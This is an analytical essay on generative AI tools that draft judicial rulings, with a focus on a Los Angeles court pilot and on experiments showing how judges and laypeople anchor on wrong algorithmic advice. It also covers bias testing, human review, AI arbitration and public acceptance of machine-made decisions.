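A tentative ruling is a provisional decision that a California judge can issue before a hearing. It gives the lawyers a chance to point out mistakes before the ruling becomes final, which is an advantage over a draft that only the judge sees. But the lawyers may not know that software wrote it. The two courts' policies require disclosure only when generative AI has written the entire document, so a judge who rewrote one paragraph would apparently not have to disclose that AI wrote the rest.

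The Los Angeles court says that judges must review and edit every AI draft, and that AI will not make decisions. Its spokesman compares the tool, Learned Hand, to the research attorneys and law clerks who have long helped judges draft. The comparison is partly fair, since a judge can also adopt a clerk's draft without thinking. But she can ask a clerk what he left out and why, and his habits affect only the judges he works for. Courts in ten states use Learned Hand, so a slant in its drafts could affect many more cases.

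Nathan Hochman, the county's district attorney, accepts the comparison but draws the opposite conclusion. He told the *Los Angeles Times* that even a clerk's tentative view "greatly influences" a judge who has not yet taken a position. A judge outside the pilot said that a draft becomes a reference point even for someone who rejects it. Both describe anchoring, but neither offers evidence of how strongly drafts anchor judges. Other opponents object to the whole project. *Keep humans on the bench* is by Kralik, a retired judge of the same court who had thought there was more time before computers replaced judges and clerks.

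The court's accounts of the pilot are hard to reconcile. Its executive officer told CalMatters that judges were using the tool to help draft tentative rulings. A spokesperson said that testing used motions the court had already decided and that adoption was months or years away. The contract, however, allows tests on live cases. In June, the Daily Journal's *LA Superior Court judges are testing AI. What does that mean?* (2026) quoted Lawrence Riff, who supervises the court's civil judges, as saying it was "not true" that judges were using generative AI to draft orders. These statements could all be accurate if the software has drafted rulings only in closed cases, but the court has not made clear whether it has.

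Testing the tool on motions already decided protects litigants and lets the court compare each draft with a ruling the judge reached without it, but it can't show whether the draft would have changed that ruling. The court says it evaluates the tool as it would a law clerk, for accurate research, sound analysis and neutral writing. These criteria assess the draft but don't measure its effect on the judge. To measure that effect, the court could have the judge record a provisional outcome in some live cases before she opens the draft, then count how often she switches to the software's answer.

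### Draft decisions on claims of racial bias

California's Racial Justice Act of 2020 lets people challenge a conviction or sentence on the grounds that racial bias affected it. Prisoners file petitions directly with the court. If a judge finds that a petition has merit, the court appoints a lawyer, and briefs and hearings can follow before a judge rules on the claim.

CalMatters reports that at a luncheon in March 2026, the two judges who lead the Los Angeles court's criminal branch said Learned Hand could help with these petitions. According to a judge who attended, they said it could generate tentative decisions on whether to deny a petition or let it proceed. Klapper and the court's executive officer denied any such plan. A spokesperson later confirmed that the contract permits this use but said it "has not commenced in any way". Klapper had also given Riverside's administrators the Racial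 Justice Act as an example of work they might want to hand over.

The judge who described the luncheon called the idea outrageous and feared that courts would get stuck on the software's first analysis. Elizabeth Lashley-Haynes, a public defender who specialises in these cases, said that assessing the racial meaning of words used in a trial is far beyond AI's ability. That claim can be tested, and language models may turn out to recognise coded language well, perhaps better than some judges.

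When software drafts the ruling on a prisoner's petition and the petition fails at the first stage, the prisoner may never get a lawyer who could point out what the draft missed. A wrongly advanced petition takes up the court's time, but both sides can still argue about it. The court could let the software recommend only that a petition proceed, and require a judge to read every other petition without a draft. This would save less work, but it would keep a mistaken draft from ending a valid claim.

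### Rulings that judges had to withdraw

Review by a judge is the main safeguard in both Pakistan and California, and it has already failed in US federal courts. Judges in Mississippi and New Jersey withdrew rulings that generative AI had helped draft and that contained serious factual errors. CalMatters reports that the US Senate investigated both. Anyone who compared the rulings with the case files could have found such errors, so the release of the rulings shows that nobody in the judges' chambers had checked them properly.

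The known cases do not show how often AI mistakes get into rulings. Damien Charlotin, a researcher who tracks AI mistakes in court, has documented hundreds by litigants, lawyers and judges worldwide, including nearly 90 cases in California courts since August 2024. Most involve lawyers or people representing themselves. Judges may make fewer of these mistakes, or people may be less likely to catch them. A judge checks lawyers' filings as part of her job, but a lawyer who suspects a judge of using AI has to accuse the person deciding the case.

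Known errors are also the easiest to find. If a draft had only described one party's evidence more sympathetically than the other's, the judge would probably never have had to withdraw it.

### Is the model itself biased?

A drafting tool meant to make rulings fairer could add its own bias. CalMatters notes that language models have a history of race and gender bias. Klapper does not claim that his product is free of it, but he argues that courts can test software for bias more easily than they can test people. That is right in principle, but as of May 2026 Learned Hand had not published its test results. The Pakistan trial examined the judges' rulings, so it did not test JudgeGPT's drafts for bias.

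The simplest test for bias uses pairs of files that are identical except for a name suggesting the person's race or gender. Suppose a tool drafts rulings for 500 such pairs, and denies the request only for the Black-sounding name in 60 pairs and only for the white-sounding name in 20. Some of these 80 differences would be chance, because language models can answer the same request differently each time. But chance alone should split them about evenly, and a split of 60 to 20 is very unlikely without bias. Testers should also compare the reasons in the drafts, because two drafts can reach the same outcome while describing one person as troubled and the other as dangerous.

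Learned Hand combines several companies' models with its own instructions, so testers would have to run the complete product and repeat the test whenever a supplier changes a model. Racial Justice Act petitions need a different method. If a prisoner claims that prosecutors treated him more harshly because he is Black, changing his race in the file also changes the claim. A court would instead need a set of old petitions that experienced lawyers on both sides had assessed independently, including valid claims that judges had dismissed. If the court used only the judges' past decisions as the standard, it would mark a tool correct for repeating their mistakes.

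## Why do people accept wrong advice, and what makes human review real?

Tests can show how often a tool's advice is wrong, but the harm also depends on how many mistakes the judge catches. Psychologists study this by giving people advice that contains errors and comparing their answers with those of people who got no advice. Almost all the participants have been students or online volunteers, not judges. Wrong advice often makes their answers worse, but how much worse depends on the task and on when they see the advice.

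### How wrong advice gets through

A person who already has an answer has less reason to look for evidence against it. In *Humans inherit artificial intelligence biases* (Vicente and Matute, 2023), 169 psychology students diagnosed an invented disease by judging whether dark or light cells were more common in a series of pictures. Half of them also saw suggestions from a fictitious AI, which was right on 50 pictures and wrong on ten where the split was fairly close. Students with the AI misjudged 2.2 of those ten pictures on average, compared with 0.7 for students without it. Looking carefully would usually have been enough to catch the error. In a second experiment, with 199 online volunteers, the AI group made more of these errors as the task went on. The other group made few throughout, so growing reliance on the AI is a more likely explanation than tiredness.

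Even without software, judges can base decisions on little information. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi cite a 1975 study in which judges said they weighed many factors when setting bail but seemed to rely almost entirely on the prosecutor's recommendation. A tool may therefore replace an older shortcut rather than a careful reading of the file.

Anchoring is a separate problem because it can affect even a person who reads everything. In one online test, researchers altered the COMPAS scores of 40 real defendants from Broward County, Florida. They subtracted three points for one group of participants and added three for the other, within the limits of the scale. The participants' own risk ratings averaged 3.9 in the first group and 6.0 in the second. On average, the difference between the two groups' ratings was 57% of the difference between the scores they saw. In an earlier test with 225 participants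 and unaltered scores, people predicted reoffending correctly 54% of the time without the score and 51% with it, a difference that could be due to chance. COMPAS alone was right 65% of the time, but seeing its scores did not make the participants more accurate.

People may also defer to software because it seems objective, but the evidence for this is weaker. In Vicente and Matute's first two experiments, participants who copied more of the AI's errors also rated it as more accurate. Their trust may have caused the errors, or they may have trusted the AI because they hadn't noticed its mistakes. The correlation disappeared in a third experiment, in which about 81% of participants noticed mistakes and many still followed the advice. *Human Decision Making with Machine Assistance* (Grgić-Hlača, Engel and Gummadi, 2019) cites another experiment, in which advice described as statistical influenced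 people much less than advice described as human.

Workload gives judges a practical reason to accept an algorithm's advice. techyes' *Pretrial risk assessment algorithms research* (2024) describes research by Esthappan, who found that some judges used risk scores for efficiency in hearings that often last less than five minutes. Volunteers in online experiments seldom face such time pressure, so their results may understate its effect. But they also have much less at stake than judges, which could make them more careless.

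Fear of blame can make judges rely on a tool less or more. According to Esthappan, judges often deferred to the scores when they thought a charge had more to do with poverty or addiction than with danger, because a mistake would do little harm to their reputations. This suggests that they may rely on the tool less when a mistake could end up in the news. A judge who expects the tool to protect her from criticism would rely on it more in such cases, although Ozer and colleagues found that following an algorithm did not reduce the public's blame.

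### The same score, but a different response

Green and Chen (2019), in *Disparate Interactions*, tested whether people respond differently to a risk score depending on the defendant's race. The 554 online participants, all laypeople in the United States, each read short profiles of 25 real defendants and estimated how likely each defendant was to miss court or be arrested before trial. One group also saw a risk score about as accurate as those used in American courts. The score already made enough errors for the study, so Green and Chen did not add any.

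They measured the score's influence like this:

I = (t − c) / (r − c)

Here c is the average estimate for a defendant from people without the score, t is the average from people with it, and r is the score. If people estimate 40% without the score and 50% after seeing a score of 60%, I is 0.5. The average value of I was 0.61, so participants gave the score more weight than their own judgment.

When the score was lower than people's unaided estimate, it had about the same influence for Black and white defendants. When it was higher, its influence was about 26% greater for Black defendants (0.68) than for white defendants (0.54). These higher scores raised the estimates themselves by 7.5 percentage points for Black defendants and 6.3 for white defendants, a smaller difference that was statistically significant in only one of two analyses.

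Participants also predicted a higher risk than the score did more often for Black defendants (30%) than for white ones (22%). Race had no significant effect on these departures from the score once Green and Chen accounted for other facts. Participants were adding risk for earlier arrests, convictions and missed court dates, which the score had already counted and which were more common among the Black defendants. A judge could make the same mistake by treating a high score and a long record as two separate reasons for detention.

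The score helped participants overall. Among defendants who committed no violation, participants wrongly predicted one 17.7% of the time without the score and 14.8% of the time with it. The error rate for the score alone was 10.1%. However, participants could not tell how accurate the score was, though they were better at recognising how much it had influenced them. The more confident they were, the worse they did.

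### When people barely changed their minds

Grgić-Hlača and colleagues found much less influence. Their 103 participants were American laypeople, most of whom said they had served on a jury. Each predicted whether 50 defendants from Broward County would reoffend within two years, saw a computer program's prediction, and then answered again. The participants knew the program was right 68% of the time. They changed only 390 of 5,150 answers, 340 of them towards the advice, and their accuracy rose from 60.2% to 61.6%.

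This result conflicts less with the anchoring experiments than it seems to, because participants had committed to an answer before seeing the advice, and yes-or-no answers don't show small shifts in judgment. Someone whose estimate of the risk rises from 20% to 40% still answers "no".

In a study by Grgić-Hlača and colleagues, advice that predicted reoffending was at least as persuasive as advice that predicted no new crime, when measured by the percentage drop in participants' disagreements with it. Disagreements fell by 26%, from 309 cases, when the advice predicted reoffending, and by 18%, from 1,149 cases, when it predicted no new crime. The paper concludes that predictions of no new crime had more effect, but participants had disagreed with those predictions far more often to begin with.

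In further experiments, telling participants after each case whether the defendant had reoffended did not make them rely on the program more, even when its early advice was mostly right. Paying them for correct answers did not increase their reliance either, but paying them to follow the advice did. Each of these groups had only 20 people, so the experiments could have missed moderate effects. The last result is still a reason for caution in courts that reward judges for agreeing with a tool.

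### Errors that outlast the tool

Vicente and Matute also tested what happens when the AI is switched off. In their second experiment, people who had used the AI misjudged 18% of the problem pictures after it was switched off, while people who had never had it misjudged 5%. In the third, with 197 online volunteers, the error rate was 37% with the AI and still 33% afterwards. Participants may have learned the AI's mistake as if it were the correct rule. If a court withdrew a biased risk score, its judges might therefore keep applying the same bias.

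*How human–AI feedback loops alter human perceptual, emotional and social judgements* reports that people became more biased after repeated contact with biased AI in several other kinds of task. People can also learn good habits from AI. The American Arbitration Association's *Can AI Make Lawyers Better?* describes a randomised trial in which law students who used AI early in a legal exercise did better later, when they worked without it. Vicente and Matute tested people within a single session, so their experiments don't show whether a copied error would last for months.

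### Do judges behave like volunteers?

No experiment from 2025 or 2026 appears to have given sitting judges or practising lawyers advice with planted errors. Agudo, Liberal and colleagues (2024), in *The impact of AI errors in a human-in-the-loop process*, defend using laypeople by citing earlier work in which laypeople behaved like professionals. Vicente and Matute cite a study of mental health emergencies in which biased advice strongly influenced both experts and non-experts. Expertise therefore does not guarantee protection against wrong advice, but neither finding is about judges.

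Agudo and colleagues also point to RisCanvi, which estimates the risk of reoffending for prisoners in Catalonia. Officials disagree with it 3.2% of the time, although only 18% of the prisoners it labels high risk go on to reoffend. These figures suggest excessive trust but don't prove it, because the 18% applies only to the high-risk label, and officials may be agreeing mostly with sound low-risk ratings.

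The field evidence is more reassuring because judges often override risk tools, but the number of overrides doesn't measure the quality of their review.

### What an override rate hides

Suppose a tool makes 1,000 yes-or-no recommendations, of which 200 are wrong, and a judge overrides 100 of them. Her override rate is 10% whichever ones she picks, but 100 errors remain if she overrides only wrong recommendations, and 300 if she overrides only correct ones.

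| Which recommendations she overrides | Wrong ones caught | Correct ones accepted | Errors left |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 wrong ones | 100 of 200 | 800 of 800 | 100 |
| 100 at random | 20 of 200 | 720 of 800 | 260 |
| 100 correct ones | 0 of 200 | 700 of 800 | 300 |

Each override of a wrong recommendation removes an error, and each override of a correct one adds an error. If W is the number of wrong recommendations, O the number of overrides and R the number of overrides that are right, then:

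errors left = W + O − 2R

Overriding therefore reduces errors only if more than half of the overrides are right. A judge who overrode these recommendations at random would be right only one time in five.

Real reviewers can fall short of this. In the experiment in *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026), the AI's advice was right 75% of the time, and participants overrode it in 30.5% of trials. For every 1,000 yes-or-no recommendations, that would mean overriding 97 wrong ones and 208 correct ones. Participants did better than chance, since overriding the same number at random would have caught only about 76 wrong recommendations. But their overrides would still have raised the number of errors from 250, the number if they had accepted every recommendation, to 361.

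Williams recommends measuring how often people accept correct output separately from how often they catch incorrect output. These rates are in the middle columns of the table. A court would still have to weigh the two kinds of error against each other, and it can calculate the rates only where it knows the right answer.

### Can human review make a bad tool respectable?

Many rules permit risky tools if a person reviews the output. R Street Institute's *Due Processing* reproduces a framework from the National Center for State Courts that classifies pretrial risk scores and sentencing recommendations as high-risk. The framework's safeguard for these tools is that a person reviews the output and a person makes the final decision.

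Ben Green, who co-wrote *Disparate Interactions*, criticised such rules in a 2022 article on government algorithms. He argues that they assume people can detect and correct a tool's mistakes, but the evidence suggests they often can't. In his view, requiring human review therefore creates a false sense of security. An agency can justify adopting a flawed tool by saying that a person will check it, and when something goes wrong, the agency and the vendor can blame that person. Green would require agencies to justify using the tool at all, show evidence that the proposed human review works, and submit both for public approval.

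Chen, Hermstrüwer and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating the judicial human–AI fairness gap*, had 7,651 participants evaluate decisions about sentencing, bail and arbitration. Participants considered an algorithm's decisions less fair than a human's, but the gap disappeared when a human reviewed the algorithm's recommendation, even minimally. Among Black liberals, the review closed only part of the gap. Chen and colleagues warn that a nominal check could make a seriously flawed process look legitimate, which they call "human-washing". Demir, Rose and colleagues (2026), in *AI, Human, and Hybrid Judges*, also found that people viewed decisions made jointly by a human and an AI much like human ones.

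These studies measured how fair people thought the decisions were, not whether the review caught errors. In-Mind's *Human oversight of AI* finds strong evidence that adding a human makes people more willing to adopt AI, but only limited evidence that it reduces the risks.

Green argues that a court should not treat the human as proof that the tool is safe. He does not propose removing the human, so his argument is compatible with the reply that human review sometimes works, as it did when the Dane County judge rejected needlessly harsh recommendations. It is also compatible with the reply that a person can be held responsible in a way that software can't. Corrêa et al. (2025), in *Better together*, note that people widely see responsibility as leading to fairer outcomes. The Dane County trial fits Green's argument well, because researchers measured the judge's performance instead of assuming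 it.

Deciding who should do the checking is harder. The EU's AI Act requires competent people to oversee high-risk systems, and courts may give that job to the judges who use them. Banks (2026), in *Judges-in-the-loop?*, concludes that the job is too big for those judges alone. *From human-in-the-loop to institutional oversight* (2026) proposes dedicated bodies, since judges may lack full control over the systems they supervise. Williams similarly complains that judges in New York have to improvise their own tests of AI tools. Dividing the work between judges and dedicated bodies makes sense because a judge can notice that a recommendation does not suit the defendant in front of her, but only somebody with data from many cases can discover that the tool is too harsh on a whole group.

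### Deciding before seeing the output

Agudo and colleagues tested whether people resist wrong advice better if they judge the case first. They gave 150 Spanish laypeople three criminal cases, each with seven witness statements that pointed clearly towards guilt or innocence. A fictitious AI rated the probability of guilt correctly in the first two cases and wrongly in the third. Half of the participants saw the AI's rating before judging, and the other half judged first.

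In the third case, judging before seeing the wrong rating protected people's initial judgments much better than their final ones. Initially, 66.2% of those who judged first were right, compared with 36.8% of those who had already seen the rating. The first group then saw the rating too, and when they had to confirm or change it, only 43.2% gave the right answer, compared with 34.2% of the other group at the same step. This last difference could be due to chance.

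Only 25 of the 150 participants accepted the AI's wrong rating, but only 58 gave the right answer. The other 67 chose "medium", which was between the AI's rating and the one the evidence supported. The 83% override rate alone would have suggested that participants were judging independently, although more than half of those who overrode the AI were still wrong.

Seeing the AI's advice first also helped when the advice was right. In that case, 63.2% of people who saw the advice first judged both cases correctly, compared with 35.1% of those who had not yet seen it. The case for judging first therefore depends on how often the tool is wrong. Agudo and colleagues cite a later experiment by Green and Chen in which people who answered both before and after seeing a risk score were the most accurate.

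Even people who have practised without the tool need to judge each case before seeing its advice. In Vicente and Matute's third experiment, people misjudged 7% of the problem pictures while working alone, but 37% as soon as they began using the AI.

A recorded first judgment may not protect the final one, but when the court learns the outcome of a case, the record can show whether switching to the tool's answer helped. *Beyond AI advice* (2026), whose data include laypeople's predictions of rearrest, argues for combining independent human and AI judgments instead of showing people the AI's answer. This would prevent anchoring, but in a court the formula that combined the judgments would determine the ruling, so the use would be decisional.

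### Warnings, explanations and planted errors

The wording of a warning affects how much wrong advice people accept. In *Warning people about the risk of AI error mitigates human acquisition* (Vicente and Matute, 2026), one group learned that the AI was wrong 20% of the time and another that it was right 80% of the time. Although the two messages are equivalent, people followed less wrong advice and copied less of the AI's bias when the message stressed its errors. A general warning about errors and bias also reduced copying. In the last experiment, however, people who had the AI's advice and a warning still made more errors than people working alone. The participants were again laypeople doing the tissue task.

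A warning of the kind required in *Loomis* had less effect. In the online test with real COMPAS scores, some participants also read the part of that warning about minority offenders. They were right 53.5% of the time, compared with 51.0% for those who saw only the score, a difference that could be due to chance. The warning did not include the score's error rate, which a court could easily add, so participants had little idea how much to discount the score.

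Explanations seem less promising. Vicente and Matute cite a large review that found that explanations had no significant effect on how well people and AI perform together. In *When Modalities (Dis)Agree*, adding explanations and a breakdown of the advice made people more compliant without making them better at telling good advice from bad. They accepted correct advice in 77.4% of cases instead of 67.8%, but caught wrong advice in 35.4% of cases instead of 43.8%.

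The most direct way to test reviewers is to plant errors. A court could give judges closed or invented cases in which the tool's output was sometimes wrong, and count how many errors they caught. A small test would reveal little about one judge, because if she caught 10 of 20 errors, her true rate could be anywhere from about 30% to 70%. Pooling the results of many judges would show much more reliably whether review works in that court. The results would probably overstate how many errors judges catch in real cases, since judges who know they are being tested are likely to check more carefully.

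Such exercises might also train judges. Vicente and Matute report that in some studies, people who saw an AI fail early were less inclined to follow it later. Judges might then reject good advice too, so the exercise should include correct output and measure how often they accept wrong advice and how often they reject correct advice.

### Questions, reasons and disclosure

When a tool shows the judge a question instead of a recommendation, the judge has no answer to copy. This should help with anchoring, and Dominguez Braswell's checkpoints, which are untested, are based on this idea. Experiments in which people did better when they answered first support it only indirectly, because the participants still received an answer afterwards. A useful trial would compare asking "What distinguishes this defendant from others with the same charge?" with giving a recommendation, on cases that include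 planted errors.

Courts that require written reasons usually require them only when a judge departs from the recommendation, as Kentucky did, so following it is easier. Requiring reasons for following it too would remove that advantage, but the dispute over *Loomis* showed that a judge who gives respectable reasons may not have thought independently.

Participants in Green and Chen's study were poor judges of their own accuracy but fairly good at recognising how much the score had influenced them. It may therefore be more useful for a court to ask the judge what she would have decided without the output, and what in the file supports her final decision. Judges may be less frank than anonymous volunteers, especially if an appeal court will read their answers.

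Disclosing a tool's output to the parties puts it in front of people with a strong incentive to find mistakes. The employee in the dismissal case would know at once that the draft had left out her manager's email. A lawyer could point out that a risk score already included the defendant's old arrests, so that the judge didn't count them twice. This argument rests on how courts work, not on an experiment. It is weaker for people without lawyers and when nobody has time to read the output before the judge rules.

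### Audits by group

The score in Green and Chen's experiment was well calibrated and left out race. The unequal responses arose when people used it, so a court that checked only the software would have missed them.

If judges recorded a first estimate of risk before seeing the score, the court could audit their responses to it by using Green and Chen's formula to calculate the score's influence for each racial group. Suppose judges' first estimates for both Black and white defendants average 40%, the score is 60%, and their final estimates average 54% for Black defendants and 51% for white defendants. The score's influence is then 0.7 for Black defendants and 0.55 for white defendants, even though the score was the same for both. The court should then compare defendants with similar records, because judges may be responding to something other than race. If there are few cases per judge,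 the audit could show that a courthouse has a problem without showing which judges are responsible.

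## Should a machine ever decide a case?

If judges miss too many of a tool's mistakes, a court can try to improve their review or stop relying on it. Some senior judges expect courts to adopt automatic decisions (level 6) for small disputes, while others think only people can judge. Better models could settle the disagreement about how good the software is, but people could still disagree about whether a machine can judge even if the software never made a mistake.

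### The case for automatic decisions

Sir Geoffrey Vos, who as Master of the Rolls is the head of civil justice in England and Wales, has given practical reasons in several speeches for letting machines decide some cases. Vos (2025), in *Keynote speech by the Master of the Rolls*, suggested that injured people might prefer to have software set their compensation on established principles rather than wait perhaps two years for much the same figure from a judge. According to the Law Gazette, he predicted in February 2026 that people were "very likely" to want machines to decide minor disputes once they understood how much time and money this would save.

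Delay can be unfair in itself. A worker who is owed £3,000 and cannot wait a year for a hearing may settle for half, while the employer can afford to wait.

People already accept some automatic decisions. Vos (2026) notes in *The implications of the development of artificial intelligence on the judiciary* that eBay decides 60 million disputes a year within 24 hours, 90% of them reportedly without human involvement. But a buyer who loses on eBay can still go to court, whereas the losing party in a court case can only appeal.

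Supporters also expect machines to be more even-handed. In *I would rather be judged by a robot*, Downes (2026) summarises Zoe McCallum's argument that AI knows the law thoroughly, decides the same way at any time of day, and is less biased than people.

If that is right, a human veto can make a fair rule unfair. Suppose software decides whether to release 100 Black and 100 white defendants, and makes 20 mistakes in each group. Judges then review the decisions and correct ten mistakes in each group, but they also reverse two correct decisions for white defendants and nine for Black defendants. That leaves 12 mistakes in the white group and 19 in the Black group. The review reduces mistakes in both groups but creates a racial gap that the software did not have. Whether a court should keep the review depends on how much inequality it will accept in return for fewer mistakes.

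In bail cases, a court could avoid part of this choice by letting an algorithm's release decisions take effect automatically and sending every proposed detention to a judge. Nobody would go to jail on a machine's decision alone, and judges could not reject recommendations for leniency more often for Black defendants, as they did in Virginia. This would not work in most civil cases, where a ruling for one side harms the other.

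Another argument for level 6 is that courts may reach it anyway without admitting it. Vos finds the line between machine-made and machine-assisted decisions the hardest part of the subject. He expects that a judge with 1,000 recommendations to review would inevitably approve them, because a person takes much longer to check a decision than a machine takes to make one. An openly automatic decision with a proper appeal might then protect people better than a ruling that a judge has signed but barely read.

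### How consistent are AI judges?

In 2025 Eric Posner and Shivam Saran gave OpenAI's GPT-4o a fictional war crimes appeal that 31 US federal judges had decided in an earlier experiment. Versions of the case varied in how sympathetic the defendant was and whether precedent supported the lower court. The judges had been influenced more by sympathy than by precedent, while GPT-4o was influenced more by precedent. GPT-4o is now several generations old. In their 2026 follow-up, *Silicon Formalism*, GPT-5 gave the legally correct answer every time in a dispute over which state's law applied, while federal judges did so 52% of the time.

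These results support the claim that software applies rules more consistently than judges do, at least in short hypothetical cases with a clear legal answer. They are weaker evidence that software judges better, because a judge who departs from precedent for a sympathetic defendant may be biased or may be using discretion that the law allows.

Two models can also disagree even if each is consistent. Vos asks what should happen when two machines reach opposite answers. A court would have to choose a model, and that choice would determine the outcome of some cases before anyone filed them. Replacing the model could change the result of similar cases from one day to the next.

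Another concern is that the parties could easily sway an AI judge. Vos reports that Andrew Bell, the Chief Justice of New South Wales, worries about how readily chatbots withdraw a confident answer when challenged. Vos also cites experiments in which machines gave equally compelling reasons for opposite results.

Testers could measure how much the quality of the writing affects outcomes by rewriting the arguments in closed cases so that the other side has the better-written brief, without changing the facts or legal points. They should also rerun the original files to see how many outcomes change by chance. If 3% of outcomes change on a rerun and 15% change after the rewrite, the quality of the writing probably determines the outcome in about 12% of cases. Human judges are open to persuasion too, so it is fair to compare the machine's rate with theirs.

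### What the human does in AI arbitration

In arbitration, the parties agree to let a private decision-maker settle their dispute. The American Arbitration Association, which organises such cases, offers an "AI Arbitrator" for construction disputes between two parties that need no witnesses. According to the American Arbitration Association's *AI Arbitrator*, a case goes through these steps:

1. The parties submit their arguments and evidence, and the software summarises them. The parties correct any errors.
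2. The software produces a timeline and summaries of the case and its main issues, and the parties comment on them.
3. A human arbitrator edits the software's summaries of the key issues and gives it feedback on its analysis of them.
4. The software drafts an award. The human arbitrator reviews it, changes it if necessary and issues it.

The software produces a draft ruling (level 5), despite the product's name. The American Arbitration Association describes it as mainly a tool for analysis and summary, and says that a human always decides. But under the association's *AI Led Arbitration Rules* (2025), the parties consent to let the AI "make a preliminary decision in the case", which the human arbitrator then reviews, validates and finalises. The arbitrator therefore sees a proposed outcome before issuing the award and may anchor on it.

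The parties can correct a summary that misstates their evidence, but they never see the software's analysis of the key issues or its draft award. If the software draws the wrong conclusion from a correct summary, only the arbitrator can catch the error before the award is final. Showing the parties the draft would reduce this risk, as California's tentative rulings can.

The American Arbitration Association makes the human arbitrator responsible for finding and correcting the software's mistakes, according to its October 2025 page *Your Questions Answered About the AAA AI Arbitrator*. Neither this page nor the product page reports how often arbitrators change the proposed outcome, which would be the most useful figure for judging the human review.

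The association reports that cases finish 20–25% faster and cost at least 35% less. It gave the same figures before the launch, based on "early testing", so they may not reflect many real disputes.

### Does consent change the matter?

Vos (2026), in *AI in Arbitration*, sees little reason to stop businesses from choosing a machine to settle their disputes, since they already choose who will settle them and which law governs their contract. A court is different because it imposes its decision on people who never agreed to the method. He adds that replacing human judges in England would require legislation.

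Consent is most convincing when people can refuse without losing much. Both sides must opt in to the AI Arbitrator, and if either declines, they get ordinary arbitration. But Vos expects AI arbitration clauses to become widespread, and a consumer who accepts a shop's standard terms has hardly chosen how to resolve a future dispute. A defendant in jail who can have a machine's decision today or a judge's next week is under even more pressure. The parties' consent also doesn't cover anyone else, such as a child whose parents agree to let software settle custody.

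Parties willing to let a machine decide their case still need to know what they are agreeing to. Law360's *AI Use In Arbitration Faces Red-Line Questions* describes a Canadian decision that set aside an arbitral award because of overreliance on AI. The article raises the question of how anybody could detect such overreliance without an obvious sign like an invented citation. Parties who openly chose an automatic decision could not complain that a human had relied too much on the machine, though they could still object that the decision was wrong.

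### Would a human appeal be enough?

Vos thinks people may come to accept routine automatic decisions if they can appeal to a human judge. He considers the right to appeal to a human important because courts are the last place where people can challenge a company or the state. But he has asked whether every case should keep a final human appeal, and has not settled on an answer.

As Vos notes, appeal courts do not normally overturn a decision just because they would have seen the facts differently. If they deferred to a machine in the same way, no human would ever decide whether the tenant or the landlord was telling the truth. To prevent that, the appeal would have to be a new hearing, ideally one where the judge formed a view before seeing the machine's ruling.

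Suppose software decides 10,000 small claims and gets 1,000 wrong. If appeals come from 40% of the people who wrongly lost and from 2,000 who rightly lost, judges hear 2,400 cases instead of 10,000. That saves a lot of work, but 600 wrong decisions stand even if the judges make no mistakes. Whether this is worse than the present system depends on how many wrong decisions human judges make and how many of the people harmed by them appeal. A fee for appealing would save more work, but mainly by discouraging people who cannot afford it.

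### What does the public accept?

Barysė and Sarel asked Lithuanians in 2021 how much automation would produce the fairest result at each stage of judging. Their introduction mentions 296 participants, but their analysis covers 269. About a fifth of the 269 were in the legal profession, and just over half had some experience of court. For gathering information, 40% chose an intermediate level of automation. Only 17–21% chose that level for analysing information, choosing an outcome and carrying out the decision, and a low level was the most popular choice for these stages.

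Participants' views did not differ significantly across the three later stages, so they were about as wary of automated analysis as of automated decisions. Lawyers differed from the other participants only on the last stage, where they wanted somewhat less automation. The researchers recruited people through Facebook groups, universities and a legal news site, so the percentages may not hold for Lithuania as a whole.

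Chen, Stremitzer and Tobia (2022), in *Having Your Day in Robot Court*, tested what makes an automatic decision seem fair. In their first experiment, 1,710 Americans read about a man who lost a claim for a $2,500 camera, was refused bail or received the maximum sentence for manslaughter. The second, with 5,086 people, used only the bail case. The stories varied in three ways: whether a person or an algorithm decided, whether the man had a hearing, and whether anyone could work out how much each factor had counted in the decision. When the algorithm held the hearing, the man spoke to a computer that transcribed his words. Participants rated the fairness of the procedure from 1 to 7.

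| Change to the procedure | Effect on rating, first experiment | Effect on rating, second experiment |
|---|---|---|
| A human decides instead of an algorithm | +0.47 | +0.58 |
| There is a hearing | +0.30 | +0.29 |
| The decision is easy to understand | +0.31 | +0.30 |

People viewed an algorithm that offered a hearing and an understandable decision about as favorably as a human who offered neither. When the human also offered both, people preferred the human.

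The gap was not significantly larger for the prison sentence than for the camera. This is surprising because some UK judges were open to automating small claims but not decisions about prison.

Chen and colleagues also estimated why people thought the algorithm was less fair. Doubts about its accuracy explained 29% of the gap, and doubts about its thoroughness 27%. The belief that it would not understand the man's perspective explained 12%, and the feeling that he had less of a voice only 2%. These estimates rest on strong assumptions that the researchers could not test, but they suggest that more accurate software would gain acceptance if people believed it was accurate. Participants trusted the algorithm less even though they had read that both decision-makers were highly accurate.

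In the Harris Poll's *Judicial System Sentiment* (2023), 43% of 2,002 US adults agreed that they would prefer an AI judge to a human one in a potential hearing. The figure was 61% among Black Americans and 53% among people of colour as a whole. Distrust of human judges may explain the difference, since about eight in ten Black Americans said that a court had treated them or someone they knew unfairly, compared with six in ten Americans overall.

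The poll probably overstates support, because people agreed or disagreed with statements that all favoured AI, and some people tend to agree with any statement in a survey. The racial pattern may not hold generally. In the later experiment by Chen, Hermstrüwer and colleagues, human review reduced doubts about algorithms least among Black liberals. In the Harris poll, 51% would rather use an AI judge if it meant a shorter wait, so some of those who would choose a machine may just want a faster court.

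### Which objections could better models answer?

According to UNSW's *Judging AI use in our courts and tribunals* (2026), law professor Lyria Bennett Moses separates an AI judge's outputs (its content and decisions) from its outcomes and processes. Better models can improve the outputs. Objections about errors and bias concern outputs, and testing can settle them, although Vos says most countries have neither built nor tested the specialised models they would need.

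The objection that machines miss nuance is also partly testable. Downes replies to McCallum that people sense countless differences between cases that they cannot name, and that AI is still a toy compared with the human brain. If so, judges should make better decisions than software when they meet people in person. Impressions that judges cannot put into words can also conceal prejudice.

Lord Sumption, a retired UK Supreme Court judge, says that AI cannot empathise with people's "aspirations, their failings and their follies" (*Lord Sumption warns AI should never replace human judges*, Scottish Legal News). Part of empathy is noticing what matters in somebody's life, for example that a defendant missed court because her child was in hospital. Software can learn to notice such things, perhaps better than a judge who has five minutes for each case. Sumption also predicts that people will be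 less willing to accept losing a case when a machine decides it. Experiments by Chen and colleagues support this prediction so far, but they also suggest that people could become less reluctant as they come to trust the software's accuracy.

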